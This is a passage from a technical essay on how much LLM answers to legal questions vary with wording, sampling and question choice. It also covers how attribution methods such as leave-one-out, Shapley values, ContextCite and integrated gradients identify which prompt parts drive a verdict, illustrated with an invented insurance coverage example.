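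$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid W)\big]}_{\text{within wordings}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid W]\big)}_{\text{between wordings}}$$

$Y$ is the verdict, scored 1 or 0, and $W$ is the wording. The within-wording part is the average run-to-run variance. The variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for version A and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for version B, so the average is 0.17. The between-wording part is the average squared distance between each version's share and the overall 70%. Both shares are 0.2 away, so this part is 0.2² = 0.04.

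If two other wordings produce "covered" 100% and 40% of the time, the overall share is again 70% and the total variance is again 0.21, but 0.12 of that variance is within wordings and 0.09 is between them.

| "Covered" under each wording | Within wordings | Between wordings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 50% | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| 100% and 40% | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.21 |

The split matters because more runs average out the variation within a wording but not the variation between wordings. Someone who happened to pick the 100% version could run it a thousand times and report, with a tiny margin of error, a figure 30 points away from the average of the two. To deal with variation between wordings, the researcher has to try more wordings or give a reason why one of them states the question best.

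A budget of 20 runs can be spent in different ways. For $V$ wordings drawn at random from the many reasonable ones, with $R$ runs of each, the variance of the estimated share is

$$\frac{\text{between}}{V} + \frac{\text{within}}{V \times R}$$

With the figures from the first pair, running one wording 20 times gives a standard error (the typical size of the estimate's error) of 22 percentage points, while running 20 wordings once each gives 10 points. The second plan is better for estimating the overall lean, but it can't show how much of the variation came from the wording, since each wording has only one answer. Running ten wordings twice each gives 11 points and allows a rough estimate of that share.

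Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) accepted that limitation in *Brittlebench*. They altered the questions in eight standard tests with typos, stray punctuation, added text and paraphrases, and recorded whether each model still answered correctly. In most of the open models, the alterations accounted for about half of the variance in correctness, and differences in difficulty between questions accounted for the rest. In GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the alterations' share was over 25%. The researchers ran each version only once, so they describe these shares as upper bounds that may include some run-to-run variance. The effect on accuracy also depended heavily on the type of alteration. On the multiple-choice tests, the most harmful word-level change, such as a typo, lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 6.5 points on average, while the most harmful paraphrase lowered it by only 0.4. For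 GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning, the figures were 9.3 and 5.7. A carefully typed legal prompt would avoid some of these problems, but not all.

The share of variance due to the prompt, the model and repeated sampling can change with the feature of the answer being measured. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase and Gonnermann-Müller, 2026) attributed 36% of the variance in the originality of models' answers to the prompt, 41% to the choice of model and 11% to repeated sampling. For the quantity of output, the prompt accounted for 4%, the model for 51% and repeated sampling for 34%. Shares measured on the length or style of legal answers may therefore not hold for their verdicts.

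### Error bars for a set of questions

A study of a model's legal ability uses many questions, and the choice of questions adds another source of variation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger population of possible ones. The law of total variance then splits the variance of the scores into differences between questions and differences between runs on the same question. In his example, where question difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, asking each question twice instead of once cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and asking six times cuts it by five ninths. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions.

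Miller also warns against treating repeated answers to one question as independent observations. This affects one of Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's conclusions. They report that Claude 3.5 agreed with the court's actual decision in 52.9% of its answers, with a margin of about 1 point, and conclude that it did slightly better than chance. The standard formula gives that margin for 10,000 independent answers. But they ran 500 questions 20 times each, and Claude gave the same verdict every time on almost 90% of them, so the 10,000 answers contain little more information than 500 would. To generalize to legal questions of this kind, the margin should be about 4 points, and the resulting range of 49% to 57% doesn't rule out chance.

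Related questions cause the same problem. In a reading test where several questions share a passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one. Purushothama and colleagues' insurance prompts are also grouped this way, with several forms of each scenario.

The right margin depends on what the figure is for. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), say that evaluators should state openly whether they are measuring benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on the specific questions in the test, and *generalized accuracy* is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Snell cares about one question, so only the variation between runs and wordings matters to him. A regulator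 that wants to know how a model handles insurance disputes needs generalized accuracy, which has a wider margin.

In an example from NIST's *New Report*, the announcement of that publication, a group of models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments are logically valid, but the sources of variation differed. On the table problems, the models answered each question more consistently, and more of the variation came from some questions being harder than others. On the logic problems, more of it came from inconsistent answers to the same question, so repeated runs would be more informative there than on the table problems.

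Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured both parts for more than 100,000 pairs of models. In comparisons of two models on the same questions, run-to-run noise was usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions, so averaging over repeated runs made the comparisons much more precise. On a coding test, lowering the temperature from 0.8 to 0.2 left the total noise about the same but moved most of it from the runs to the questions. The wordings for which the model answered "covered" in 100% and 40% of runs show why. If the model gives its verdict in the first token, at temperature zero it would always answer "covered" to the first wording and "not covered" to the second. The variance within wordings would fall from 0.12 to zero, and the variance between them would rise from 0.09 to 0.25.

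*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) adds temperature and the choice of *grading model*, a language model that scores other models' answers, to the sources of variation. In its tests on safety ratings and political ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% too small because they left out some of these sources. As questions were added, the reported margin of error shrank but the error from using a single wording and a single grading model did not, so the margin became less likely to include the true value. In the safety test, differences between grading models accounted for 44% of the variance of the average score, and repeated runs for less than 0.5%.

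Messing also found that prompt wording explained only 2.7% of the variance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which Romanou and colleagues attribute over half of the variance to their alterations. The two results are compatible. Messing used four ordinary wordings without typos and measured variance in the average score over many questions, where wording effects that help on one question and hurt on another mostly cancel out. Romanou and colleagues measured the variance of individual answers, so these effects didn't cancel. For the same reason, Messing's finding that repeated runs add very little variance shouldn't be applied to a single case, because a court deciding about one trampoline has no other questions to average over.

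### Stable, calibrated and correct

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. A model that answers "covered" in every run and rates its confidence at 95% is stable, but it is badly calibrated if such answers are right only 60% of the time.

Testing whether 70% agreement between runs means a 70% chance of being right likewise requires many questions with known answers, so the 20 trampoline runs can't settle it.

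Rabanser and colleagues measured these properties separately for 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models worked as *agents*, which carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as a web browser, and rated their own confidence at the end. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, but consistency barely improved, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models' runs differ more because these models have more ways to approach a task. On one of the two tests, the models' average confidence became more accurate over time, but they got no better at giving higher confidence to their successes than to their failures.

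Stability and accuracy are loosely related. When Atil and colleagues included worked examples in the prompts, models tended to answer more consistently on the tasks where they were more accurate. That pattern is hard to see in Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's disputes, which had divided the judges who decided them. GPT-4o changed its answer between runs on 43% of the questions and Claude 3.5 on 10.6%, yet GPT-4o's answers matched the courts' decisions 53.9% of the time, about as often as Claude's.

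## Which parts of the prompt drove the answer?

GPT-4o's and Claude 3.5's answers matched the courts' about equally often, but that comparison doesn't show which facts or clauses affected either model's answers.

To show how researchers find this out, the trampoline example needs one more invention. Snell's real policy didn't define "landscaping", so suppose that this one does, as "altering the visible features of land". Two parts of the prompt are of interest: the definition, and the detail that Snell set the trampoline at ground level behind retaining walls. Suppose too that the model gives its verdict in the first token, so that anyone who can see its probabilities can read off the figure for "covered" without sampling. The invented figures are:

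| The prompt contains | Probability of "covered" |
|---|---|
| Definition and detail | 0.70 |
| Definition only | 0.68 |
| Detail only | 0.50 |
| Neither | 0.20 |

### Leaving out one part at a time

*Leave-one-out* ablation deletes one part of the prompt, keeps the rest, and measures how far the probability falls. Deleting the definition lowers it from 0.70 to 0.50, so the definition scores 0.20. Deleting the detail lowers it from 0.70 to 0.68, so the detail scores 0.02. A prompt with $d$ parts takes $d+1$ measurements, one for the full prompt and one for each deletion.

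Someone who can't see the model's probabilities can still use this method by running each version of the prompt many times and counting the verdicts, although chance alone could easily produce a gap of 0.02 between two counts. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) uses this approach with three components per prompt and five runs per deletion. One of its prompts asks how many hours Kalinda and her mother will need for a 360-piece puzzle, gives their speeds, and tells the model to answer with a smaller number than the calculation suggests. The model gave the correct answer, 1, in all five runs. When the researchers removed the size of the puzzle and the speeds, it still answered 1 in four runs out of five. The remaining text wasn't enough to calculate this, so the model presumably guessed the answer or remembered it from its training.

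In the trampoline example, deleting both parts lowers the probability by 0.50, but their leave-one-out scores add up to only 0.22. Leave-one-out makes the detail look irrelevant because the detail adds little when the definition is present. Without the definition, the detail raises the probability from 0.20 to 0.50. Each part can produce much of the other's effect, so deleting them one at a time misses most of their combined effect.

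Lawyers know this problem from the case of two fires that merge and burn down a house. Either fire alone would have been enough, so removing one would not have saved the house, and under a strict but-for test neither caused the loss.

Legal prompts are probably prone to this, because case files repeat the same text. If the policy and the complaint both quote the definition, deleting either copy may change nothing, and then both copies score zero. Leave-one-out can also make the opposite error and count an effect twice. Suppose the policy excludes recreational equipment, and only one sentence in the facts shows that the job involved a trampoline. The exclusion has an effect only when both sentences are present, so deleting either one removes the whole effect, and each sentence gets full credit for it.

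### Dividing the effect between the parts

*Shapley values* deal with overlap by averaging. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised them in the 1950s to divide the winnings of a group among its members. Start with none of the parts, add them in a random order, and record how much each one changes the probability when it arrives. A part's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[P(S \cup \{i\}) - P(S)\big]$$

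Here $N$ is the set of all $d$ parts, $S$ is any selection that leaves out part $i$, and $P(S)$ is the probability of the answer when the prompt contains only the parts in $S$. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in $S$ come before part $i$.

Two parts can be added to the prompt in two orders. The definition adds 0.68 − 0.20 = 0.48 if it comes first and 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20 if it comes second, which averages 0.34. The detail adds 0.30 if it comes first and 0.02 if it comes second, which averages 0.16. These averages are the Shapley values, and they always sum to the whole difference between the full prompt and the bare one, which here is 0.50.

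The right figure for the detail is 0.02 if the question is how much the model's lean would have changed without the retaining walls. If the question is how much of the 0.50 to attribute to the walls, 0.16 is defensible, but half the weight in that average is on the model's response to prompts without a definition, and nobody sent it such a prompt.

The exact calculation requires the probability for every possible selection of parts. Two parts have four possible selections, but 98 sentences have about 3 × 10²⁹, so researchers sample some of the orders or use a shortcut.

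### Fitting a line to random deletions

One such shortcut comes from Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*. They delete a random selection of sentences, with each sentence equally likely to stay or go, and calculate how probable the model's original response would be given what remains. After repeating this a few dozen times, they fit a formula that predicts the result from the list of sentences present:

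$$\log\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)} \approx b + \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ is kept and 0 if it is removed, and $f(v)$ is the probability of the original response. The left side is the *log-odds*, which can take any value, whereas a straight line fitted to probabilities could predict values below 0 or above 1. The weights $w_i$ are the attribution scores. The fitting procedure, LASSO, adds a penalty proportional to the total size of the weights, which pushes small ones to exactly zero.

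The penalty lets the method work with few deletions. In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences, and 32 random deletions gave an accurate fit. That was enough because only two of the sentences had much effect. If most of them had mattered, 32 measurements couldn't have determined 98 weights. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found this pattern quite generally in summaries and answers to questions. I am less sure it holds for a legal analysis that depends on a dozen facts at once, which might need many more deletions.

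If we fit the same formula to all four versions of the trampoline prompt, without the penalty, the definition gets a weight of 1.49, which multiplies the odds of "covered" by about 4.5, and the detail gets 0.74. The Shapley values have a similar ratio, roughly two to one, because both methods average over prompts with and without the other part. But the formula only adds the weights, so it can't represent overlap between the parts. It predicts 0.76 for the full prompt and 0.26 for the bare one, and it misses all four true figures by 6 to 8 percentage points. The two sentences about Antarctica didn't overlap like this, so the formula fitted them well.

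The probability $f(v)$ is that of the exact words of one response, so deleting a sentence from the prompt can make that wording much less likely without changing the verdict. A lawyer can instead score a single statement from the response, but the method then holds all the earlier words fixed. Suppose a model reasons for a page that the job altered the visible features of the land, and then writes "covered". Given that page, "covered" is almost certain whether or not the prompt still contains the definition, so the definition scores close to zero even though it influenced the verdict through the reasoning. Generating fresh answers after each deletion and counting the verdicts avoids this problem but takes far more runs.

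Cohen-Wang and colleagues also distinguish this *contributive* attribution, which looks for what caused a statement, from *corroborative* attribution, which looks for text that supports it. A footnote in a chatbot's answer is normally corroborative. If the model misreads a clause and states the opposite, nothing in the prompt supports the statement, but contributive attribution should still point to the misread clause.

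### Slopes

Someone who has the model's weights (the numbers set during training) can use gradients instead of deleting parts of the prompt. A *gradient* here measures how fast the answer's probability changes when the numbers that represent a token change slightly. One backward pass through the model gives the gradients for every token in the prompt at once.

The four trampoline figures show how slopes relate to the other scores. Imagine a dial for each part, $u$ for the definition and $v$ for the detail, that runs from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). The simplest formula that fits all four figures is

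$$P(u,v) = 0.20 + 0.48u + 0.30v - 0.28uv$$

The last term is the overlap. At the full prompt, where both dials are at 1, the slope is 0.48 − 0.28 = 0.20 for the definition and 0.30 − 0.28 = 0.02 for the detail. These slopes equal the leave-one-out scores, so they also leave the overlap out of both parts' scores.

*Integrated gradients* start from a blank input, usually a row of meaningless padding tokens, move gradually to the real prompt, and add up the slopes on the way:

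$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $x$ is the real input, $x'$ is the blank one, and $\alpha$ is how far the input has moved from $x'$ to $x$. If both dials turn up together, the average slope is 0.48 − 0.14 = 0.34 for the definition and 0.30 − 0.14 = 0.16 for the detail. These equal the Shapley values. With a real model, the input halfway between padding and a real sentence is a set of numbers that corresponds to no text, and the model's probabilities there may mean very little.

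| Method | Definition | Detail | Cost for 98 sentences | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.20 | 0.02 | 99 measurements | Answers from many runs, or probabilities |
| Exact Shapley values | 0.34 | 0.16 | About 3 × 10²⁹ measurements | Same |
| Sparse linear fit | 1.49 (log-odds) | 0.74 (log-odds) | 32 in the Antarctica example | Probability of a given response |
| Gradient | 0.20 | 0.02 | One forward and one backward pass | The model's weights |
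| Integrated gradients | 0.34 | 0.16 | Dozens of such passes | The model's weights |

Models also compute *attention* weights, which set how much each token draws on each earlier one. Jain and Wallace showed in 2019 that these weights often correlate weakly with other measures of importance, as Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026) recount in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*. Very different patterns of attention can also lead to similar predictions, so the weights may not be reliable attribution scores.

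### All the leave-one-out scores at once

Leave-one-out takes one measurement per part, which takes a lot of compute when the parts are the tokens of a long case file. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under a certain condition, the number of model calls doesn't have to grow with the length of the prompt.

They also gradually block the model's attention to each part and measure how the answer changes. The slope of that change at the full prompt gives a first estimate of the effect of removing the part entirely. The estimate is wrong to the extent that the slope changes along the way, so they need corrections of second, third and higher order. Calculating every correction is impractical because the number of terms grows as the number of parts raised to the power of the order. Instead, they use *sketching*: they measure how the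 slopes change in a few random directions, each of which mixes all the parts, and combine the measurements so that the random errors tend to cancel. They do exact calculations for the few parts with the largest likely errors.

The method needs a number of calls proportional to $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$ to bring every estimate within an error of about $\varepsilon$ with 99% probability. Halving the permitted error therefore slightly more than doubles the number of calls. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no method that queries a model in this way can reduce the number of calls by more than a constant factor.

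The condition is that the higher-order corrections shrink fast enough. The paper calls this "stability", which is unrelated to agreement between runs. The experiment used one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, and 12 short news items, of which only the seventh answered the question. The corrections did shrink over the four orders measured. Deleting the seventh item lowered the probability of the answer most, as it should. That item was calculated exactly and the other eleven were sketched, and the estimates varied less than those from an earlier sketching method. The paper describes the experiment as a proof of concept and acknowledges that with 12 items, deleting each one in turn may be faster.

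The result is promising for long documents, but the sketch is only a faster way to compute leave-one-out scores. If either of two passages is enough to produce the answer, even a perfect sketch will score both as unimportant.

### What counts as removing a word

Deletion can leave a text that no one would write. Take out "landscaper" from "Snell, a landscaper, dug a pit", and the model may react to the broken sentence as well as to the missing information. Shilpika and colleagues keep the position and treat the word there as unknown:

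$$A_\mu = \log\frac{P(\text{response}\mid\text{prompt})}{\sum_{w} P(\text{response}\mid\text{prompt with } w \text{ at } \mu)\;P(w\mid\text{rest of prompt})}$$

Here $\mu$ is a position in the prompt and $w$ runs over every token in the model's vocabulary. The second factor in the sum is the probability the model assigns to $w$ at that position, given the text before and after it. The model predicts each token only from the text before it, so the paper derives this factor with Bayes' rule.

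Suppose the model gives "landscaper" a probability of 0.5 in that position, "contractor" 0.3 and "builder" 0.2, and that the probability of "covered" is 0.70, 0.50 and 0.40 with those words respectively. The weighted average is 0.58, so the score for "landscaper" is log(0.70/0.58), or 0.19. If the rest of the prompt made "landscaper" 98% likely and "contractor" 2%, the score would fall to 0.006, even though swapping the two words would still change the probability of "covered" from 0.70 to 0.50. A word that is easy to predict from the rest of the prompt scores close to zero, which is the overlap problem again.

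The method needs the model's log-probabilities and a lot of computing, because it tries the whole vocabulary at every position. Shilpika and colleagues applied it to seven short prompts and eight models, none with more than 1.7 billion parameters. On four tests of faithfulness, it usually did better than five older methods or came close to them.

One of their findings, relevant to anyone who writes legal prompts, is that a heading can change the quality of an answer even when no lawyer would consider it part of the facts. They gave a small Llama model a text labelled "Passage", followed by a question about when the Cassini space probe was launched, and got a rambling reply. Part of the word "Passage" had a negative score, which means that other tokens in its place would have made that reply more likely. When they changed the label to "Sentence", the model answered "The answer is 1997" and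 continued more coherently.

### Testing the scores

Cohen-Wang and colleagues test attribution scores in two ways, both based on deletion. The *top-k log-probability drop* measures the effect of deleting the $k$ parts with the highest scores:

$$\text{drop}_k = \log P(\text{response}\mid\text{full prompt}) - \log P(\text{response}\mid\text{prompt without top } k)$$

In the trampoline example, every method ranks the definition first. Deleting the definition gives a drop of log 0.70 − log 0.50 = 0.34, and deleting both parts gives a drop of 1.25.

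The *linear datamodeling score* covers all the parts. The researcher deletes random selections of parts, predicts each result by adding up the scores of those that remain, and calculates the rank correlation between the predictions and the actual probabilities. A score of 1 means the predictions rank every version of the prompt correctly. Leave-one-out predicts 0.22, 0.20, 0.02 and 0 for the four trampoline prompts, and Shapley predicts 0.50, 0.34, 0.16 and 0. Both orders match the true one, so both methods score 1, although Shapley gives the detail eight times as much credit as leave-one-out does. A lawyer can't use either test to decide which of the two figures to believe.

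Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) point out in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* that these tests also favour methods that work the same way they do. On all three sets of texts, using an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, a fast approximation of leave-one-out had the largest drop from deleting a single part, while ContextCite, which fits a linear model to the effects of random deletions, had the highest linear datamodeling score.

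Trinh and colleagues therefore measured whether the model still answered correctly. The trampoline pattern appeared in their results for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Given only the passage that ContextCite ranked first, the model recovered 57% of the accuracy it gained from the full set of passages. Deleting that passage from the full set lost only 7% of the gain, because the remaining passages could supply most of what the model needed.

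### When the model already knows

The Eleventh Circuit's opinion in *Snell* is public. A model that learned it in training might give the same verdict regardless of the prompt's details about retaining walls, and those details would then score close to zero.

Trinh and colleagues produced this situation on purpose by training three open models further on a collection of cybersecurity texts. They then asked 1,987 multiple-choice questions, each with six passages, three from that collection and three from elsewhere. After the extra training, all four attribution methods ranked the passages differently than before, with agreement between 0.34 and 0.56 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. They also tried to tell from the attribution scores which passages the model had already learned. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

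They count this as a failure, because they think a passage that supports the answer should keep its score even if the model also knows its content. That standard seems too strict when the question is what drove the answer. If the model would have given the same answer without the passage, a low score is correct, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues intended. The extra training may also have changed the rankings for reasons other than the new knowledge. Even so, a low score can mean that a clause was irrelevant, that another clause duplicated it, or that the model already knew what it said, and the score alone doesn't show which.

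### Human rights cases

Two studies of the European Court of Human Rights compare attributions with the reasons lawyers give. Both use LEGAL-BERT, a small model developed for legal text that outputs a label rather than a written answer.

Staliūnaitė, Valvoda and Satoh (2024), in *Comparative Study of Explainability Methods for Legal Outcome Prediction*, trained a language model on the facts of cases from the European Court of Human Rights. For each article of the European Convention on Human Rights, the model predicted whether the court found a violation, rejected the claim, or had no such claim before it. They scored each paragraph of the facts with integrated gradients and with *contrastive explanations*, which mask a paragraph and measure how this affects the model's choice between two particular outcomes. They then compared the scores with the paragraphs that the court's judgment refers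 to, which a program had found by matching text.

The scores barely correlated with the court's references. The correlations ranged in size from 0.003 to 0.094, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Scores assigned at random reached a correlation of 0.045, higher than any for integrated gradients.

In one child custody case, the model correctly predicted that the court would reject a father's claim that his trial was unfair. The paragraph with the highest contrastive score said that a court had dismissed his request because he hadn't filed the required documents. The judgment also relied on this paragraph. The second paragraph said that M.E., who was supposed to bring the child to meetings, had refused to cooperate. Staliūnaitė and colleagues consider the two paragraphs contradictory, since the second favours the father. I don't find this damning, because a judge who weighs both sides also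 pays attention to facts that favour the loser.

Their other test, *concept erasure*, changes the model's activations so that a simple classifier can no longer detect whether a case involves a given legal concept. If the model relies on the concept, its predictions should get worse. Staliūnaitė and colleagues report that F1 fell by at most 0.26. F1 measures accuracy from 0 to 1 by combining the share of the model's positive labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds. They call the decline insignificant and conclude that the model isn't reliably grounded in legal reasoning.

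"Insignificant" is true only in the statistical sense. For rejected claims, the score fell by two thirds, from 0.39 to 0.13, and this drop probably missed significance because few cases had the necessary annotations. The classifier could also hardly detect many of the concepts even before the erasure, so the procedure may have had little to erase. The test therefore doesn't settle whether the model used these concepts.

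Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, asked a lawyer directly. They used two methods that pick out *rationales*, the pieces of text that supposedly account for a prediction. One, called MaRC, searches for the shortest extracts that preserve the model's prediction and whose removal would change it. The other, ISR, tries several attribution methods on each case and keeps the extracts whose removal changes the prediction most. The researchers tested the extracts with two measures of faithfulness:

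$$\text{sufficiency} = 1 - \max\big(0,\; p(\hat y\mid x) - p(\hat y\mid R)\big)$$

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = \max\big(0,\; p(\hat y\mid x) - p(\hat y\mid x \setminus R)\big)$$

Here $p(\hat y\mid x)$ is the model's confidence in its prediction from the full text, $R$ is the set of extracts, and $x \setminus R$ is the text without them. In the trampoline example, the definition has a sufficiency of 0.98, so it is nearly enough by itself to support the prediction. Its comprehensiveness is only 0.20, so the model keeps most of its confidence when the definition is removed.

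After an adjustment for what the model predicts from a blank text, MaRC scored 0.61 on sufficiency and 0.78 on comprehensiveness, against 0.25 and 0.45 for random extracts. ISR scored 0.62 on comprehensiveness but only 0.28 on sufficiency, hardly better than random.

One legal expert then marked the important passages in ten cases in which the court had found a violation. A second expert saw only the extracts chosen by the first expert and by the two methods, and judged whether they supported a violation and whether they were enough to establish one. The extracts from ISR failed both tests in nine of the ten cases, and those from MaRC failed both in seven. Many were fragments such as "stated that, based", or part of a date. The first expert had mostly chosen whole paragraphs, which used fewer words in total than MaRC's extracts and kept the events in order. Three language models given the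 second expert's task did not agree with that expert reliably enough to replace a lawyer.

### Bad reasoning or a bad method?

Namazov and colleagues infer that the model lacks genuine legal grounds for its conclusions, and Staliūnaitė and colleagues say much the same. They may well be right, but the attribution method or the choice of reasons for comparison could also produce a mismatch with lawyers' reasons.

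The scraps result at least partly from the method. No expert could find a legal reason in "stated that, based", even if the model had drawn on the whole sentence around it. But this can't explain the earlier study's result, because that study scored whole paragraphs and still found almost no correlation.

The comparison is also unreliable. In *From Dissonance to Insights* (2023), two experts in human rights law marked the facts that mattered in the same cases and agreed only weakly, so no model could agree closely with both. Text matching adds further error because it also picks up paragraphs that a judgment mentions only as background.

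The faithfulness measures should help here, since they test a method against the model without relying on a lawyer. If the extracts really drive the prediction and a lawyer finds them worthless, the fault is more likely in the model than in the method. MaRC comes closest to this situation. However, it selects its extracts to be sufficient, comprehensive and short, so its good scores on sufficiency and comprehensiveness are no surprise. It did less well on another check. The model's F1 was 0.77 on the full texts, 0.58 on MaRC's extracts alone, 0.51 on random extracts and 0.73 on extracts chosen by attention weights. So we don't really know that MaRC found what the model was using.

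The best evidence of bad reasoning in these studies is the model's mistakes. In the 2024 study, LEGAL-BERT recognised only 87 of the 842 claims that the court had rejected. A model that can seldom tell when a claim will fail has probably not learned what makes one succeed, whatever its attribution scores. This is weak evidence about current chatbots, which are far larger and write out an analysis. The weaknesses of the attribution methods are more likely to apply to chatbots too.

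Changing a fact that is known to decide the case would be more informative. In Snell's, that fact is the "No" he ticked on the insurance application. A researcher could add the form and the Alabama rule to the prompt, then change only the "No" to "Yes". If the probability of "covered" stays the same, the model's answer does not depend on the ground on which the court decided. If the probability changes a lot but the attribution method gives the "No" a low score, the method has missed a known cause.

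## How can a real influence be told from chance?

Changing the "No" on Snell's insurance form to "Yes" and running each version once would be nearly useless, because one run gives very little information about a probability. In the invented policy, for example, the model answers "covered" with probability 0.70 when the definition of "landscaping" is there and 0.50 when it isn't. One run of each version gives different verdicts half the time. But if someone deletes a sentence that has no effect, the two runs still differ 42% of the time, because the model is split 70–30 with or without it. A changed verdict is therefore weak evidence that the deleted text mattered. In 15% of the pairs that test the definition, the verdict changes in the wrong direction, from "not covered" with the definition to "covered" without it.

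### How many runs an ablation needs

Twenty runs of each version are better, but still too few. Suppose the counts match the probabilities exactly, at 14 and 10. The standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{20} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{20}} \approx 0.15$$

so the 95% interval around the gap of 0.20 runs from about −0.10 to 0.50. It includes zero, which means that these 40 runs are compatible with the definition making no difference.

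Researchers often report a *p-value*, the probability of a gap at least as wide as the one observed if the deleted part had no effect. By convention, they call a gap *significant* if the p-value is below 5%. Without the sentence about the decorative wooden cap, the model answered "covered" in 8 runs instead of 14. Despite looking large, that gap isn't significant either, because an exact test gives a p-value of 11%.

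None of this shows that the definition is irrelevant. The *power* of a test is the probability that it gives a significant result when the effect is real. With 20 runs per version, the power to detect the definition's effect is only about 25%, so three experimenters out of four would miss it. The usual target is 80%, and the number of runs that each version needs is roughly

$$n \approx (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} = 7.84 \times \frac{0.46}{0.04} \approx 90$$

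Here 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% target. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, small effects take many runs to detect. Detecting the drop of 0.02 from deleting the detail about the retaining walls would take about 8,400 runs per version.

Small experiments that detect an effect also tend to overestimate its size. With 20 runs per version, a gap usually has to reach about 0.30 to be significant. The quarter of experimenters lucky enough to detect the definition's effect would therefore mostly report it as at least 1.5 times its true size.

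### Testing forty sentences

Leave-one-out ablation tests every sentence in the prompt separately, so false positives add up. If a prompt has 40 sentences and none of them matters, testing each at the 5% level still produces two false positives on average. Ranking the sentences by effect doesn't solve this. With 20 runs per deletion, deleting the top-ranked sentence would on average appear to lower the share of "covered" answers from 70% to about 47% by chance alone. That is a larger drop than the real effect of deleting the definition, which lowers the share to 50%.

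The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance level by the number of tests, here 0.05/40 = 0.00125. This keeps the chance of reporting any false influence below 5%, but detecting the definition with 80% power now takes about 190 runs per version, or nearly 8,000 in total. The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* is more lenient. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05 × 1/40, the next with 0.05 × 2/40 and so on, and accepts every sentence up to the last one whose p-value is no higher than its threshold. Under fairly mild conditions, at most 5% of the influences it reports will be false on average. That is probably good enough for finding leads, but an expert who tells a court that one particular sentence drove the answer should use Bonferroni.

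Screening all 40 sentences with 20 runs each, then testing the five that look most influential with fresh runs, takes about a fifth as many runs as the full Bonferroni design. The second test needs fresh runs because some of the five may have been selected partly by chance. The drawback is a roughly one-in-four chance that the definition won't be among the five.

All 40 comparisons also use the same runs of the full prompt. If those runs happened to split 17–3 instead of 14–6, almost every deletion would seem to matter. The full prompt therefore needs more runs than any single deletion, and about six times as many is close to ideal for 40 comparisons.

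### Pairs and probabilities

Pairing the runs removes some of the noise. Someone who runs an open model can give both versions the same seed, and so the same random draws. If the verdict is the first token, every draw that gives "covered" at a probability of 0.50 also gives it at 0.70, and the verdicts differ only in the 20% of pairs where the definition changed the answer. About 31 pairs then give 80% power, compared with 90 unpaired runs of each version. Pairing helps less with long answers, because the two texts soon diverge and the same draws then apply to different words.

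Pairing is more widely useful in studies of many cases. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether mentioning the policyholder's wealth changes verdicts across 100 insurance disputes. Some disputes are easy to win and others are hopeless. If the researcher tests the wealthy version on one set of disputes and the poor version on another, one set may be easier to win. Testing both versions on the same disputes lets the researcher subtract one result from the other within each dispute, so the differences in difficulty cancel.

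Anyone who can read the model's log-probabilities can avoid most of the sampling noise. If one reading gives 0.70 and another gives 0.50, the only noise left to check is rounding. But this works only if the first token is a good guide to the answer, and often it isn't. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) criticises a scholar's reliance on first-token probabilities and cites a 2024 study by Xinpeng Wang and colleagues, who found that these probabilities pointed to a different answer from the written one more than 60% of the time. One reason is that the same verdict can begin in many ways. Its probability is split among openings such as "Covered", "Yes" and "The insurer must pay", so the single most likely token may belong to the less likely verdict. Purushothama and colleagues' figures on insurance clauses are also based on first tokens. It seems sensible to generate a few hundred full answers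 first and check that they agree with the probabilities.

When a model reasons before it answers, the researcher can't read the probability of a verdict from a single number, so they still have to generate new answers and count the verdicts.

### Varying several features at once

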